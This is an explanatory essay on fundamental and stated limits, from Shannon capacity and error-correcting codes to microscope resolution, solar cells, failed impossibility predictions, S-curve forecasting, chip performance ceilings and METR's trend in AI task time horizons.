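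A workshop in Florida in April 1971 became famous for a talk in which Ned Weldon argued that coding was dead. He said that he and his fellow coding theorists were a small, inbred group cut off from reality, and showed a slide of rats in a crowded pen. Irwin Jacobs, who ran a company that built decoders, stood up at the back, held out a small chip and said, "This is the future of coding." No written record from the time seems to survive, so the story comes from a column the engineer Bob Lucky wrote about twenty years later.

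Costello and Forney think both men had a point. Algebraic codes had reached diminishing returns, but other kinds had not, and by 2006 electronics was about a million times faster than in 1971. Weldon's audience could have used Shannon's formula to calculate that several decibels remained to be gained, but not to work out which codes would gain them or whether anyone could afford the decoder.

Peter Elias had already introduced a more promising kind of code, the convolutional code, in 1955. In these codes, each transmitted bit depends on several recent message bits. An early decoder for them searched a branching tree of possible messages. Above a certain "cutoff rate", its average workload was unbounded, and on very noisy channels that rate was only about half of capacity. This limit came from the decoder's design, and decoders that worked differently later exceeded it.

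Better codes were especially useful to space agencies, because a distant spacecraft has little power to spare but plenty of bandwidth. In the 1970s NASA adopted a standard that placed one code inside another, a method David Forney had published in 1966. The inner code corrected most of the errors caused by noise, and the outer code corrected the bursts of errors that remained. This reduced the gap to Shannon's limit to about 2.5 dB.

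In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes at a conference in Geneva. The sender transmits the message with two sets of check bits, and shuffles the message before computing the second set. The receiver has a decoder for each set. One decoder estimates the probability that each bit is a 1 and passes its estimates to the other, which refines them and passes them back. Each decoder passes on only the new information from its latest round, since otherwise the two would keep reinforcing their own earlier estimates. After a number of rounds, most of the uncertainty about the bits is gone. The codes came within 0.7 dB of Shannon's limit. Many experts thought the inventors must have made a 3 dB error, but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year.

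More than thirty years earlier, Gallager had invented codes that could do even better. In his low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, each check involves only a few bits, and the decoder passes probabilities back and forth between bits and checks. Researchers rediscovered them in the mid-1990s and found that they worked best when some bits took part in many more checks than others. By 2001, a simulated LDPC code had come within 0.04 dB of the limit.

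In Golomb and colleagues, the engineer Andrew Viterbi blames the delay on a lack of hardware and on a research culture that expected theorems before experiments. Costello and Forney agree that LDPC codes were too complex for the electronics of the 1960s and 1970s, but find it harder to explain why people kept ignoring them until the 1990s. I find Viterbi's point about research culture plausible, because the inventors of turbo codes used simulations to show that their codes worked, and the theory came afterwards.

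| Code | Year | Gap to capacity | Power relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | – | 7.8 dB | 6.0 times |
| Golay code | 1949 | about 7.2 dB | 5.2 times |
| NASA's nested codes | 1970s | 2.5 dB | 1.8 times |
| Turbo code | 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.17 times |
| LDPC code, simulated | 2001 | 0.04 dB | 1.01 times |

These gaps are for an error rate of one bit in 100,000, except for the LDPC code, whose error rate was lower, at about one in a million. Solomon Golomb wrote in 2002 that communication systems were operating within 0.005 dB of the limit. He seems to have misread a theoretical result, a gap of 0.0045 dB for an LDPC code with infinitely long blocks. Working systems usually came within about 1 dB of the limit.

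Closing the last fractions of a decibel also adds delay. The simulated code used blocks of ten million bits, each of which would take more than five minutes to arrive over a telephone line. Capacity is attainable in the same sense as Carnot's bound, because codes can get as close to it as one likes, but only with ever longer blocks.

In 2009 the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan published polar codes. *Expansion Coding for Channel and Source Coding* (2015) notes that they provably reach capacity with simple encoders and decoders for a broad class of channels with two input symbols. In 2006 researchers had such a proof for LDPC codes only on channels that lose symbols without altering them.

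The idea behind polar codes is easiest to see on such a channel. Suppose it loses half the bits it carries. To send two bits, *a* and *b*, the sender transmits their sum (counting 1 + 1 as 0) and then *b*. The receiver can work out *a* only if both transmissions arrive, so *a* is lost 75 percent of the time. Once the receiver knows *a*, either transmission is enough to recover *b*, which is lost only 25 percent of the time. Repeating this step on pairs of pairs, and so on, pushes almost every position towards being either perfectly reliable or useless. The sender puts the message in the reliable positions and fills the others with bits the receiver already knows. On this channel half the positions become reliable, which matches its capacity of one half.

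Polar codes have been proven to close the gap to capacity only as their blocks become infinitely long, so the gap can't be given as a single figure in decibels. 5G mobile networks use polar codes for short control messages and LDPC codes for most data.

### Changing the channel

Once a code is within a decibel of capacity, a better code can't raise the data rate much. On the example telephone line, closing that gap would add only about 1,000 bits per second. Data rates have still kept growing, mainly because engineers changed the channel.

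Telephone modems went from 33,600 to 56,000 bits per second in 1998, when a new standard let data travel directly over the digital links that by then joined most telephone exchanges. The standard used no error-correcting code. It mainly reduced the noise, because data that entered the network in digital form avoided the rounding errors that exchanges add when they turn an analogue signal into numbers. Broadband then used a much wider band on the same copper wires, reaching frequencies of more than a million hertz. Neither change violated the limit of 30,000 bits per second, because that figure was for a band of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise.

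Wireless engineers increased capacity by adding antennas. With two at each end, the receiver picks up two different mixtures of the two transmitted signals and can separate them as one solves two equations for two unknowns. This works if the signals take sufficiently different paths, for instance by bouncing off buildings. A single path with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000 can carry about 10 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. Splitting the same power equally between two separate paths reduces the ratio on each to 500, but because capacity grows only logarithmically with power, each path can still carry about 9 bits, for a total of 18. Doubling the power on the single path would raise its capacity only to about 11 bits.

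Optical engineers do the same by putting several glass cores in a single fibre. In October 2026, TechSpot's *Researchers set a real-time fiber record* (2026) reported that a Chinese team had sent 3.2 petabits (3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second through 10.3 kilometres of fibre. According to 周's *我国团队创造世界最大单纤双向实时光传输容量纪录* (2026), the fibre had 24 cores and the team used three wavelength bands. One of the engineers told the newspaper that this rate was 32 times the ceiling of about 100 terabits per second for ordinary single-core fibre using two bands.

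Each core carried about 133 terabits per second, so most of the gain came from using 24 cores. 柯 (2026) reports in *我国再次刷新光通信传输领域世界纪录* that the team's previous record, set in March, was 2.5 petabits per second. Both records are for two-way transmission in real time. Laboratories have reached higher totals by recording the signals and decoding them later.

### A theorem about a model

Lundheim lists Shannon's theorem with Carnot's bound and Einstein's speed limit as fundamental limits that scientists discovered within about a century. Carnot's bound depends on the second law of thermodynamics, and Einstein's limit on his two postulates. These are claims about nature that an experiment could in principle disprove. Shannon's theorem, however, is proved mathematically for a channel with the specified noise, so no experiment can refute it.

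If a modem reliably carried 40,000 bits per second over the telephone line in the example, engineers would look for an error in the description of the line, which might have less noise or a wider bandwidth than they thought. They would not need to revise information theory.

The theorem needed a more careful proof than Shannon's. In 1949 the mathematician Joseph Doob wrote in a review that it was "not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable", a remark he later regretted. Other mathematicians filled in the details over the following decades. Thomas Cover, an information theorist at Stanford, writes in an article with Golomb and colleagues that all of Shannon's assertions proved correct.

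The model may not fit the channel. Shannon described the parts of his model as "suitably idealized from their physical counterparts". The formula for the telephone line, for example, assumes that noise does not depend on the signal. In a glass fibre, intense light slightly changes how the glass transmits light, so strong signals disturb one another. Past a certain point, increasing the power makes reception worse, while the formula predicts steady improvement. Engineers need a different model to find the limit for fibre.

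The capacity of even a simple channel can be hard to find. In 1961 Shannon studied channels on which two people send at the same time and interfere with each other. In one, each person sends a 0 or a 1 and both receive the product of the two. Cover noted in 2002 that nobody had yet worked out which combinations of rates this channel allows.

Capacity also limits only the number of bits, regardless of their meaning, which Shannon called "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Better speech compression would let the same 30,000 bits per second carry more conversations without changing the line's capacity. Other researchers soon tried to apply information theory well beyond communications, and Golomb recalls that Shannon was sceptical of these attempts.

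## Stated limits that were later passed

No engine has exceeded Carnot's bound, no signal has travelled faster than light and no code has exceeded Shannon's capacity. Other limits that scientists announced with equal confidence were later passed. Some followed correctly from an assumption that engineers later found ways to avoid. Some came from models that left out part of what living cells do, and others were never supported by a sound argument.

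### Assumptions that engineers dropped

In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe worked out how fine a detail a light microscope can show. Light is a wave and spreads out after passing through a lens, so even a perfect lens turns a point into a small blur. If two points are too close together, their blurs merge. The smallest separation at which they still look like two is

*d* = λ/(2*n* sin α),

where λ is the wavelength, *n* measures how much the material in front of the lens slows light, and α is half the angle of the cone of light that the lens collects. For green light and a very good lens, *d* is about 180 nanometres. The bacterium *E. coli* is about 1,000 nanometres long, so biologists could see its outline but little of what was inside. The formula is on a memorial to Abbe in Jena, and according to the Max Planck Society's *About Stefan Hell's research*, people considered the limit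 insurmountable.

Electron microscopes show finer detail by using a shorter wavelength, but they are hard to use on living cells. Another method is to light the specimen in narrow stripes, which combine with its fine details to make a coarser pattern that the lens can pass. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2014* (2014) explains that this improves resolution by at most a factor of two, as long as the specimen glows in proportion to the light falling on it.

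The physicist Stefan Hell got further by giving up that proportionality. His microscope scans the specimen with two laser beams. The first makes dye molecules glow in a spot of the usual size. The second has a dark point at its centre, and it forces the molecules around that point to give up their energy before they can glow. Both beams are as blurred as Abbe's formula requires. But a molecule that is already switched off cannot be switched off any further, so a stronger second beam simply leaves a smaller glowing spot in the middle. Its width is

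*d* = λ/(2*n* sin α √(1 + *I*/*I*ₛ)),

where *I* is the peak intensity of the second beam and *I*ₛ is the intensity that switches off roughly half the molecules. When *I* is 99 times *I*ₛ, the spot is a tenth as wide as Abbe's formula allows. Hell published the idea in 1994 and demonstrated it in 2000.

Eric Betzig and William Moerner shared the 2014 chemistry prize with Hell for their work on single molecules. If a blur is known to come from one molecule, the centre of the blur gives the molecule's position. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of photons (particles of light) detected, so 100 photons locate the molecule to within a tenth of Abbe's distance. This works only if the glowing molecules are far apart, but a detailed picture needs molecules that are close together, so Betzig lit up only a few at a time. In 1997 Moerner had found a fluorescent protein that light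 could switch back on after it went dark. Using a protein of this kind, Betzig and his colleagues switched on a few scattered molecules with a weak flash, located them, bleached them permanently and repeated the process with others. By 2006 they had mapped a protein in a thin slice of a cell this way.

The Academy writes that Hell's formula removes Abbe's limit, while Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* says that the limit "still holds". They refer to different claims. No lens focuses visible light more sharply than Abbe calculated. But it was wrong to infer that nobody could tell apart two molecules closer than *d*, because that inference assumed that both glow at the same time.

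The Shockley–Queisser limit on solar cells rests on a more obvious assumption, that the cell has a single junction, meaning one light-absorbing semiconductor. William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated the highest efficiency of such a cell in 1961. The semiconductor has a "band gap", the least energy a photon needs to free an electron. Weaker photons pass through unused. Stronger photons free electrons, but their energy above the gap quickly turns into heat. A wide gap therefore wastes many photons, while a narrow one wastes much of each photon's energy. The cell must also emit some light itself, because anything that absorbs light well also radiates well. With the best possible gap, a cell can turn at most about 33 percent of the energy in ordinary sunlight into electricity. Shockley and Queisser calculated 30 percent, using a simplified solar spectrum.

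Engineers can pass 33 percent by stacking two materials. A photon of green light carries about 2.3 electronvolts (eV), and silicon has a gap of 1.1 eV, so a silicon cell wastes over half of that energy. A layer of perovskite, a type of crystal, can have a gap of about 1.7 eV. Placed on top of the silicon, it wastes only about a quarter of the green photon's energy and lets weaker photons through to the silicon. The limit for two layers is about 45 percent.

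The Chinese manufacturer LONGi reached an efficiency of 35.5 percent with a silicon-perovskite tandem cell in July 2026, up from 33.9 percent in November 2023 (Ojha, 2026, *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*). A larger cell of 261 square centimetres reached 34.3 percent. Stacking doesn't guarantee an efficiency above 33 percent. The record for cells that stack perovskite on an organic material is 28.04 percent, according to Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026).

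The Shockley–Queisser limit applies only to solar cells with a single junction, and it still holds for them. The best of these cells convert about 29 percent of ordinary sunlight. Stacking junctions gets round the limit, just as adding cores to a fibre gets round the capacity of one core. A stack with an unlimited number of layers could convert about 68 percent of ordinary sunlight. No stack can exceed the 95 percent that Carnot's formula gives for heat flowing from the Sun's surface, at 5,800 K, to surroundings at 300 K.

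### Models that left something out

A protein that controls a gene has to find one short site among millions of letters of DNA. A formula from the 1910s, by the Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski, gives the fastest rate at which randomly wandering molecules can hit a target:

*k* = 4π*Da*,

where *D* measures how quickly they spread and *a* is the size of the target. For a typical protein and a target half a nanometre across, this comes to about 2 × 10⁸ hits per second at a concentration of one mole per litre. In 1970 Arthur Riggs and his colleagues measured about 7 × 10⁹ for the lac repressor, a protein that switches off a group of genes in *E. coli*.

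The usual explanation is that the protein slides along the DNA, which makes the target tens of nanometres long and raises *k* accordingly. Sliding the whole way would be slow, because a random walk keeps retracing its path and takes a hundred times as long to get ten times as far. Mixing sliding with hopping avoids this. Asimov Press reports that researchers observed this behaviour directly in 2007, using a fluorescently labelled lac repressor.

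The explanation for the 1970 measurement is still open to dispute. In 2009 the biochemist Stephen Halford argued that the speed came from electrical attraction between the protein and the DNA, which is strong in the low-salt solution that Riggs used. He thought that proteins do not exceed the diffusion limit at the salt levels found in cells. Smoluchowski's formula holds under either explanation, because it describes molecules that move freely in three dimensions with nothing pulling on them.

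The physicist John Hopfield found a similar gap in 1974, in the theory of how accurately cells build proteins. A cell matches each three-letter word of its genetic code to the right building block. The right one binds more tightly than a wrong one, by some energy Δ*E*. If molecules bind and leave freely and nothing drives the process, it is at equilibrium, and the share of errors is at least about

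*e*^(−Δ*E*/*kT*),

where *k* is now Boltzmann's constant. With a Δ*E* of 4.6 *kT*, this is 1 in 100. Hopfield calculated that living things were about a thousand times more accurate than any equilibrium model allowed, according to Asimov Press.

His explanation was "kinetic proofreading", which checks each molecule twice:

1. A molecule binds, and most of the wrong ones soon fall off. Of those that stay, about 1 in 100 is wrong.
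2. The cell spends chemical energy to move the bound molecule into a second state. This step almost never runs backwards.
3. The molecule has another chance to fall off before the cell uses it. Wrong ones are again about 100 times as likely to leave, so only about 1 in 10,000 of those that remain is wrong.

The extra accuracy depends on the energy used in step 2. Without it, molecules could enter the second state directly from the surrounding fluid, and the second check would repeat the first. The cell also throws away some correct molecules after using energy on them, and the highest accuracy requires a very slow process that uses a lot of energy.

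Hopfield did not refute the equilibrium bound, which still holds for any process that runs without a supply of energy.

### Arguments that were wrong from the start

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the American astronomer Simon Newcomb predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flying machine and that it would carry "nothing heavier than an insect". He argued that doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so a machine's disadvantage grows with its size. He repeated the argument in a magazine essay that Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flight.

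Newcomb's scaling was correct, but lift depends on more than wing area. It is

*L* = ½ρ*v*²*SC*,

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* is the speed, *S* is the wing area and *C* depends on the shape and tilt of the wing. Doubling the size of the machine therefore requires only about 41 percent more speed. Newcomb knew that speed mattered. In the version of the essay reprinted in Newcomb's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he explains that a tilted plane can carry any weight if it moves fast enough. A few pages later, he leaves speed out of the scaling argument.

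Suppose the watchmaker's machine weighs one gram, has a wingspan of 10 centimetres and flies at 3 metres per second. A version a hundred times larger in every dimension would weigh a tonne, have a wingspan of 10 metres and need to fly at 30 metres per second, roughly the same as a modern light aircraft. But it would need ten times as much power per kilogram as the small machine, and this was the real difficulty until light petrol engines overcame it.

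Newcomb also overlooked a machine that had already flown. In May 1896 Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, launched a 25-pound steam-powered model that flew about 3,300 feet over the Potomac River, as Smithsonian magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* recounts. Another of Newcomb's objections was that an aeroplane would fall "a dead mass" once it stopped. When Langley's model ran out of steam, it glided down so gently that Alexander Graham Bell, who was watching, thought it ready to fly again immediately.

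Langley then built a much larger version of the same design to carry a pilot. It collapsed on launch in October 1903 and again that December. A curator quoted by Smithsonian magazine says that Langley had not understood how the loads on a structure grow with its size. So Newcomb's law, which he had expressly limited to machines "on the same model", was a good guide to how an enlarged copy would perform. But Newcomb also concluded that "no possible combination" of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air, and the Wrights refuted that much broader claim by building a different design.

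Alexander Bickerton, a chemist who had taught Ernest Rutherford, made a simpler mistake about rockets in 1926. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke reprinted his argument in *Profiles of the Future*, from which Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, gives long extracts. To escape the Earth's gravity, a projectile needs a speed of 7 miles a second, or about 11.3 kilometres a second. Its energy of motion per gram is then

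½*v*² ≈ 63,500 joules ≈ 15,180 calories.

Bickerton noted that nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500 calories per gram, only a tenth of the energy it needs to lift itself away from the Earth. He concluded that a Moon rocket was basically impossible.

Both numbers are right. The mistake is to compare a gram of fuel with a gram of payload, as if all the fuel had to escape too. A rocket burns its fuel and leaves it behind, so the ratio of ten means only that each gram of payload needs at least ten grams of nitroglycerine. A rocket needs more than that, because its exhaust carries away some of the energy. If all the energy of nitroglycerine went into the exhaust, the exhaust would leave at about 3.5 kilometres per second, and by the rocket equation the starting mass would be

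*e*^(11.3/3.5) ≈ 25

times the final mass. That is a large rocket, but not an impossible one.

Clarke also criticised Bickerton's choice of fuel, since kerosene and liquid oxygen release more energy per gram than nitroglycerine, but even hydrogen and oxygen supply only about a fifth of the energy Bickerton said was needed. His calculation proves that no explosive can carry its entire mass away from the Earth, but nobody had proposed that. The Soviet Luna 2 carried half a ton to the Moon in 1959, and most of its several hundred tons of propellant never rose more than a few miles.

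Bickerton could have consulted measurements published seven years earlier. Goddard (1919), the American rocket pioneer, had found that ordinary powder rockets turned only 2 percent of their fuel's heat into exhaust motion and expelled the exhaust at about 1,000 feet per second. With exhaust that slow, a rocket would need to start with about 10¹⁶ times its final mass to escape the Earth. Goddard's redesigned rockets expelled exhaust at almost 8,000 feet per second, which reduces the required starting mass to about 100 times the final mass.

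### Why these cases give no failure rate

Clarke collected mistaken predictions to show that experts who call something impossible are very often wrong. His examples can't show how often, because he chose only predictions that had failed. People retell the story of Newcomb and the Wright brothers because it has a surprising ending. Few people remember the critics of a machine that never worked, and the Paris Academy stopped examining perpetual motion proposals in 1775.

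Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off dynamite in the sky. In a 1901 article, Newcomb correctly rejected the idea, though this judgement is rarely quoted. He thought it as absurd as raising the tide in New York Harbor with explosives. He also wrote in the article that no process could reveal a single molecule, which Moerner disproved in 1989.

Retelling also makes mistakes look worse than they were. In Clarke's version, Richard Woolley, the British Astronomer Royal, said "Space travel is utter bilge" in 1956, a year before the first satellite. A letter in Times Higher Education quotes him more fully, dismissing "all this writing about space travel" and saying that going to the Moon would cost as much as a major war. Woolley knew about the plans for satellites. He was also close to right about the price, since the Apollo programme cost about 25 billion dollars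 and the Korean War had cost the United States about 30 billion.

These stories are popular with people who want to dispute some other limit. *Historical Perspective*, an account of Newcomb's error, appears on a website named after Johann Bessler, the inventor known as Orffyreus. But Newcomb's error about aeroplanes has no bearing on whether Bessler's wheel worked. Newcomb anticipated this kind of reasoning when he wrote that having seen many wonders is no reason to think that nothing is impossible.

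### Questions to ask of a stated limit

The cases are more useful for showing how a limit can fail. A careful reader could have caught several of the mistakes at the time by asking:

- **Does the limit rule out something that already exists?** Langley's model had flown five years before Newcomb predicted that the first flyer would carry only an insect. Cells were already more accurate than the equilibrium bound.
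- **What number does the argument give for the case in dispute?** Newcomb asked whether any size of machine could support a human being, but never calculated the largest size that could fly.
- **What does each quantity refer to?** Bickerton's argument collapses once someone asks which gram has to reach 7 miles a second.
- **Is the conclusion broader than the argument?** A law about enlarging one model says little about every possible model, and a limit on focusing light is not yet a limit on locating molecules.
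- **Which assumptions could an engineer change?** Shockley and Queisser's calculation is for one junction, which suggests trying two. Carnot excluded chemical reactions, and fuel cells rely on them.
- **Would spending more energy help?** It does in proofreading and in Hell's microscope, where a stronger beam gives a sharper image, but not for a spacecraft trying to pass the speed of light.

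## What a known ceiling says about the pace of progress

The experts in Clarke's collection were too pessimistic, but the American rocket engineer and writer G. Harry Stine made the opposite mistake. In May 1961, a year before Clarke's book came out, he published an article called "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative". Stine had plotted the top speed of vehicles over time, and the curve rose almost vertically. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, quotes his conclusion that "manned vehicles will be able to achieve near-infinite speeds by 1982", and possibly sooner.

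Relativity rules out the infinite speeds, and it also means that getting close to *c* takes a great deal of energy. Broderick says a 100-ton starship traveling at 99.99 percent of the speed of light would have the energy of more than 220 million megatons of TNT. Einstein's formula gives about 150 million, which is still roughly a thousand years of the world's present energy use. Stine also had a curve for energy, which showed that by 1981 one person would control as much as the entire Sun generates.

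Stine could not have used the speed of light to predict when vehicles would stop getting faster. Between the first supersonic flight in 1947 and Yuri Gagarin's orbit in April 1961, the human speed record rose from about 0.3 to 7.8 kilometres per second, or 26 percent a year. Growth at that rate would have brought it to about 1,000 kilometres per second by 1982. The actual record in 1982 was still the 11.1 kilometres per second that the crew of Apollo 10 reached in 1969 on their way back from the Moon, which is about 1/27,000 of the speed of light.

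Chemical propellant limits a rocket of reasonable size to little more than 10 kilometres per second, and this much lower ceiling would have been a better guide than the speed of light. In the 1960s the United States test-fired nuclear rocket engines that could have raised it, but cancelled the programme in 1973 without flying one, a decision nobody could have predicted from the laws of physics.

Broderick thinks Stine's curve went wrong because it joined the histories of several technologies into one line. Trains, aeroplanes and rockets each had their own ceiling, and the line kept rising only as long as new kinds of vehicle replaced the old ones. But a smooth curve through several technologies can also last a long time. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, notes that Stine's article also extrapolated the number of circuits in computers, and suggested that they might match the brain's "four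 billion neural circuits" by 1970. Measured by transistors on a single chip, that prediction was about forty years early, but the growth was real and continued for decades, while the speed curve stopped within eight years.

### Fitting a ceiling to early data

Forecasters who expect growth to level off often use a logistic curve, which is the simplest kind of S-curve:

*x*(*t*) = *K*/(1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))).

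Here *K* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the time when *x* reaches half of it, and *r* is the growth rate at the start. The growth rate at any later time is *r*(1 − *x*/*K*). When *x* is at 1 percent of the ceiling, growth is only 1 percent slower than it would be with no ceiling.

This is why knowing *c* would have helped Stine so little. Setting *K* to the speed of light lowers the 1982 forecast of 1,000 kilometres per second by about 0.3 percent. The curve then reaches half the speed of light in about 2006.

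It also makes the ceiling very hard to estimate from early data. Consider an imaginary engine working between 720 K and 288 K, for which Carnot's bound is 60 percent. Its efficiency is 2 percent at the start, 3.87 percent ten years later and 7.27 percent after twenty years. These figures lie on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 60 percent. A forecaster who had never heard of Carnot could recover that ceiling from them, because three evenly spaced points determine the whole curve. If *y*₀, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the reciprocals of the three efficiencies,

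1/*K* = (*y*₀*y*₂ − *y*₁²)/(*y*₀ + *y*₂ − 2*y*₁).

The numerator of this fraction is 0.0688 − 0.0668. Because the two numbers are nearly equal, a tiny error in one measurement can change their difference greatly. The table shows what happens if the forecaster gets the third efficiency wrong by less than 4 percent. The last column is for a forecaster who fixes the ceiling at Carnot's 60 percent and draws the curve through the first and last points.

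| Third measurement | Fitted ceiling | Forecast for year 60, fitted ceiling | Forecast for year 60, Carnot's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0% | 27% | 24% | 40% |
| 7.27% (correct) | 60% | 41% | 41% |
| 7.5% | none | 114% | 43% |

With the slightly high measurement, the fitted curve has no ceiling. It passes 100 percent efficiency before year 60 and rises to infinity within about a century, much like Stine's curve.

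Using Carnot's ceiling gives a good forecast here because the example assumes that the engine's progress ends at Carnot's bound. If the metal in the engine limited its efficiency to 30 percent, the forecast of about 41 percent would be far too high. A bound from physics reliably rules out an efficiency of 114 percent, but using the bound as *K* also assumes that engineers will eventually reach it, which was wrong by a factor of 27,000 for vehicle speeds.

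*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis on energy forecasting, finds that standard fitting methods tend to put the ceiling too low. The bias can persist even when the data cover 30 percent of the curve, and the estimates vary widely. This may help explain why energy forecasters have repeatedly underestimated solar power. To correct the bias, Wagenvoort generates artificial histories with the same growth and noise as the real one, fits curves to them, and measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short of the true ones.

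In his thesis, he compiled 120 histories of technologies spreading, some of them centuries long, and found that they follow a lopsided S-curve closely enough to support well-calibrated forecasts. But those forecasts are very wide. For solar power in 2050, his median is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, and the 90 percent interval runs from 13 to 470. The curves also describe how much people use a technology, which is capped by the size of the market, while a technology's performance may have no such ceiling nearby.

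Fitted S-curves can also be wrong in the other direction. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) used them to forecast the monthly number of papers in 148 research fields three years ahead, and compared the results with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts each value from recent values and recent errors. The median error was about the same, 36 percent for S-curves and 38 percent for ARIMA, but a few absurd forecasts raised the average error for S-curves to 985 percent, compared with 50 percent for ARIMA.

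In those cases the field had not yet grown much. An S-curve must include a period of rapid growth, and the fitting program could match flat data best by placing that period just after the data ended. In the fields on which Glavackij and colleagues compared all their methods, S-curves did slightly better than ARIMA once they were fitted to two thirds of the history, but by then much of what a forecaster would want to know has already happened.

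### Clauser's complaint and the end of chip progress

In 1967 the aeronautical engineer Francis Clauser wrote that whenever someone checks engineers' old predictions about aircraft, engines or radar, the predictions turn out to have been too cautious. In his view, the problems in front of engineers look so hard that they imagine "a natural barrier ahead" where progress will flatten off. The remark, from a study group's report at the National Academy of Sciences, appears in *Conservatives*, an extract from Richard Rhodes's *Visions of Technology*.

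Clauser did not count the predictions, and his timing, in 1967, was unlucky. Apollo 10 set its record two years later, and the speed record for crewed jet aircraft dates from 1976. Engineers who predicted a barrier to aircraft speed in 1967 would have been right.

In the early 1980s, many engineers expected that light could not print computer chip features smaller than about a micrometre, for much the same reason that Abbe's microscope could not show fine detail. They got past this limit by using shorter wavelengths and better lenses, and later by printing one layer in several exposures. Today's features are dozens of times smaller than a micrometre.

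Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, did hit a barrier. It rose from 5 million in 1978 to 3.8 billion in 2004, a factor of 760, and has not doubled since. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors ran faster without giving off more heat per unit of area. When that stopped being true, chip designers put more processors, or "cores", on each chip. Computers kept getting faster, so someone who correctly predicted the end of faster clocks would have been wrong to conclude that computers would stop improving in speed.

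Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) is one of the more careful predictions of an end to progress in GPUs, the highly parallel chips that run most AI. The research institute fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the improvement. In the model, transistors stop shrinking somewhere between about 3 nanometres and 0.7 nanometres, which is roughly the size of a silicon atom. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, until the cores become too simple to work well.

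In the model, chips most likely reach the limit on transistor size in about 2030 and the limit on the number of cores in about 2033. Their modelled performance levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. This performance range is for 32-bit numbers and excludes tensor cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI.

Chips have already entered that range. AMD rated its MI300X at 1.6 × 10¹⁴ on this measure in 2023, and Nvidia lists about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for Rubin, its main AI chip of 2026. This doesn't refute the forecast, since the upper end is still at least six times higher and the predicted plateau has not begun. But AMD reached it partly by stacking pieces of silicon, and Epoch AI had said its model left out three-dimensional designs.

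The larger gains for AI have come from using much less precise numbers, which developers found work well for many models. Nvidia gives Rubin's speed as 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on 4-bit numbers, using its tensor cores. That is 50 times the top of Epoch AI's range, but the two figures measure different quantities, because a 4-bit operation does much less than a 32-bit one. The forecast could be exactly right about 32-bit arithmetic and still be of little use for predicting when AI hardware will stop improving.

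Epoch AI bases its ceiling on the size of an atom, which is fixed, and a minimum core size inferred from past designs, which engineers might change. It cites other estimates that use different inputs. Intel expected 10¹⁵ FLOP per second around 2030. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, estimated in 2020 that the price of computation would fall by about six orders of magnitude before levelling off. Chips also have a ceiling on energy efficiency, which depends on different physics.

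### The time-horizon trend

The best-known curve of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks. The system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, so a system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

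METR's estimates of the pace of progress have risen. In January, METR (2026) estimated that models' time horizons had doubled about every 197 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a factor of ten a year. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks. METR's original 2025 paper had extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If the November trend continues, models will reach that horizon around September 2027.

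METR's time horizon trend looks fairly solid as a description of the past. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

Forecasts of a slowdown have done less well so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, noted tenfold annual growth and expected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a large share of computing budgets. There was no sign of a slowdown by November. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours. In March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*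 (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She may have abandoned it too early, since the 27 hours reached in November is not far above her median. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is loose.

METR does not fit a logistic curve to the data, saying that it has seen no slowing and that small changes in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", as with the imaginary engine. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a logistic curve and three curves that have no ceiling. All four matched the data available early in the year about equally well. With steady exponential growth, models would reach a horizon of 125 years between 2031 and 2033, and with one form of accelerating growth, between 2028 and 2032. On the curve with a ceiling, they would almost never reach even one month.

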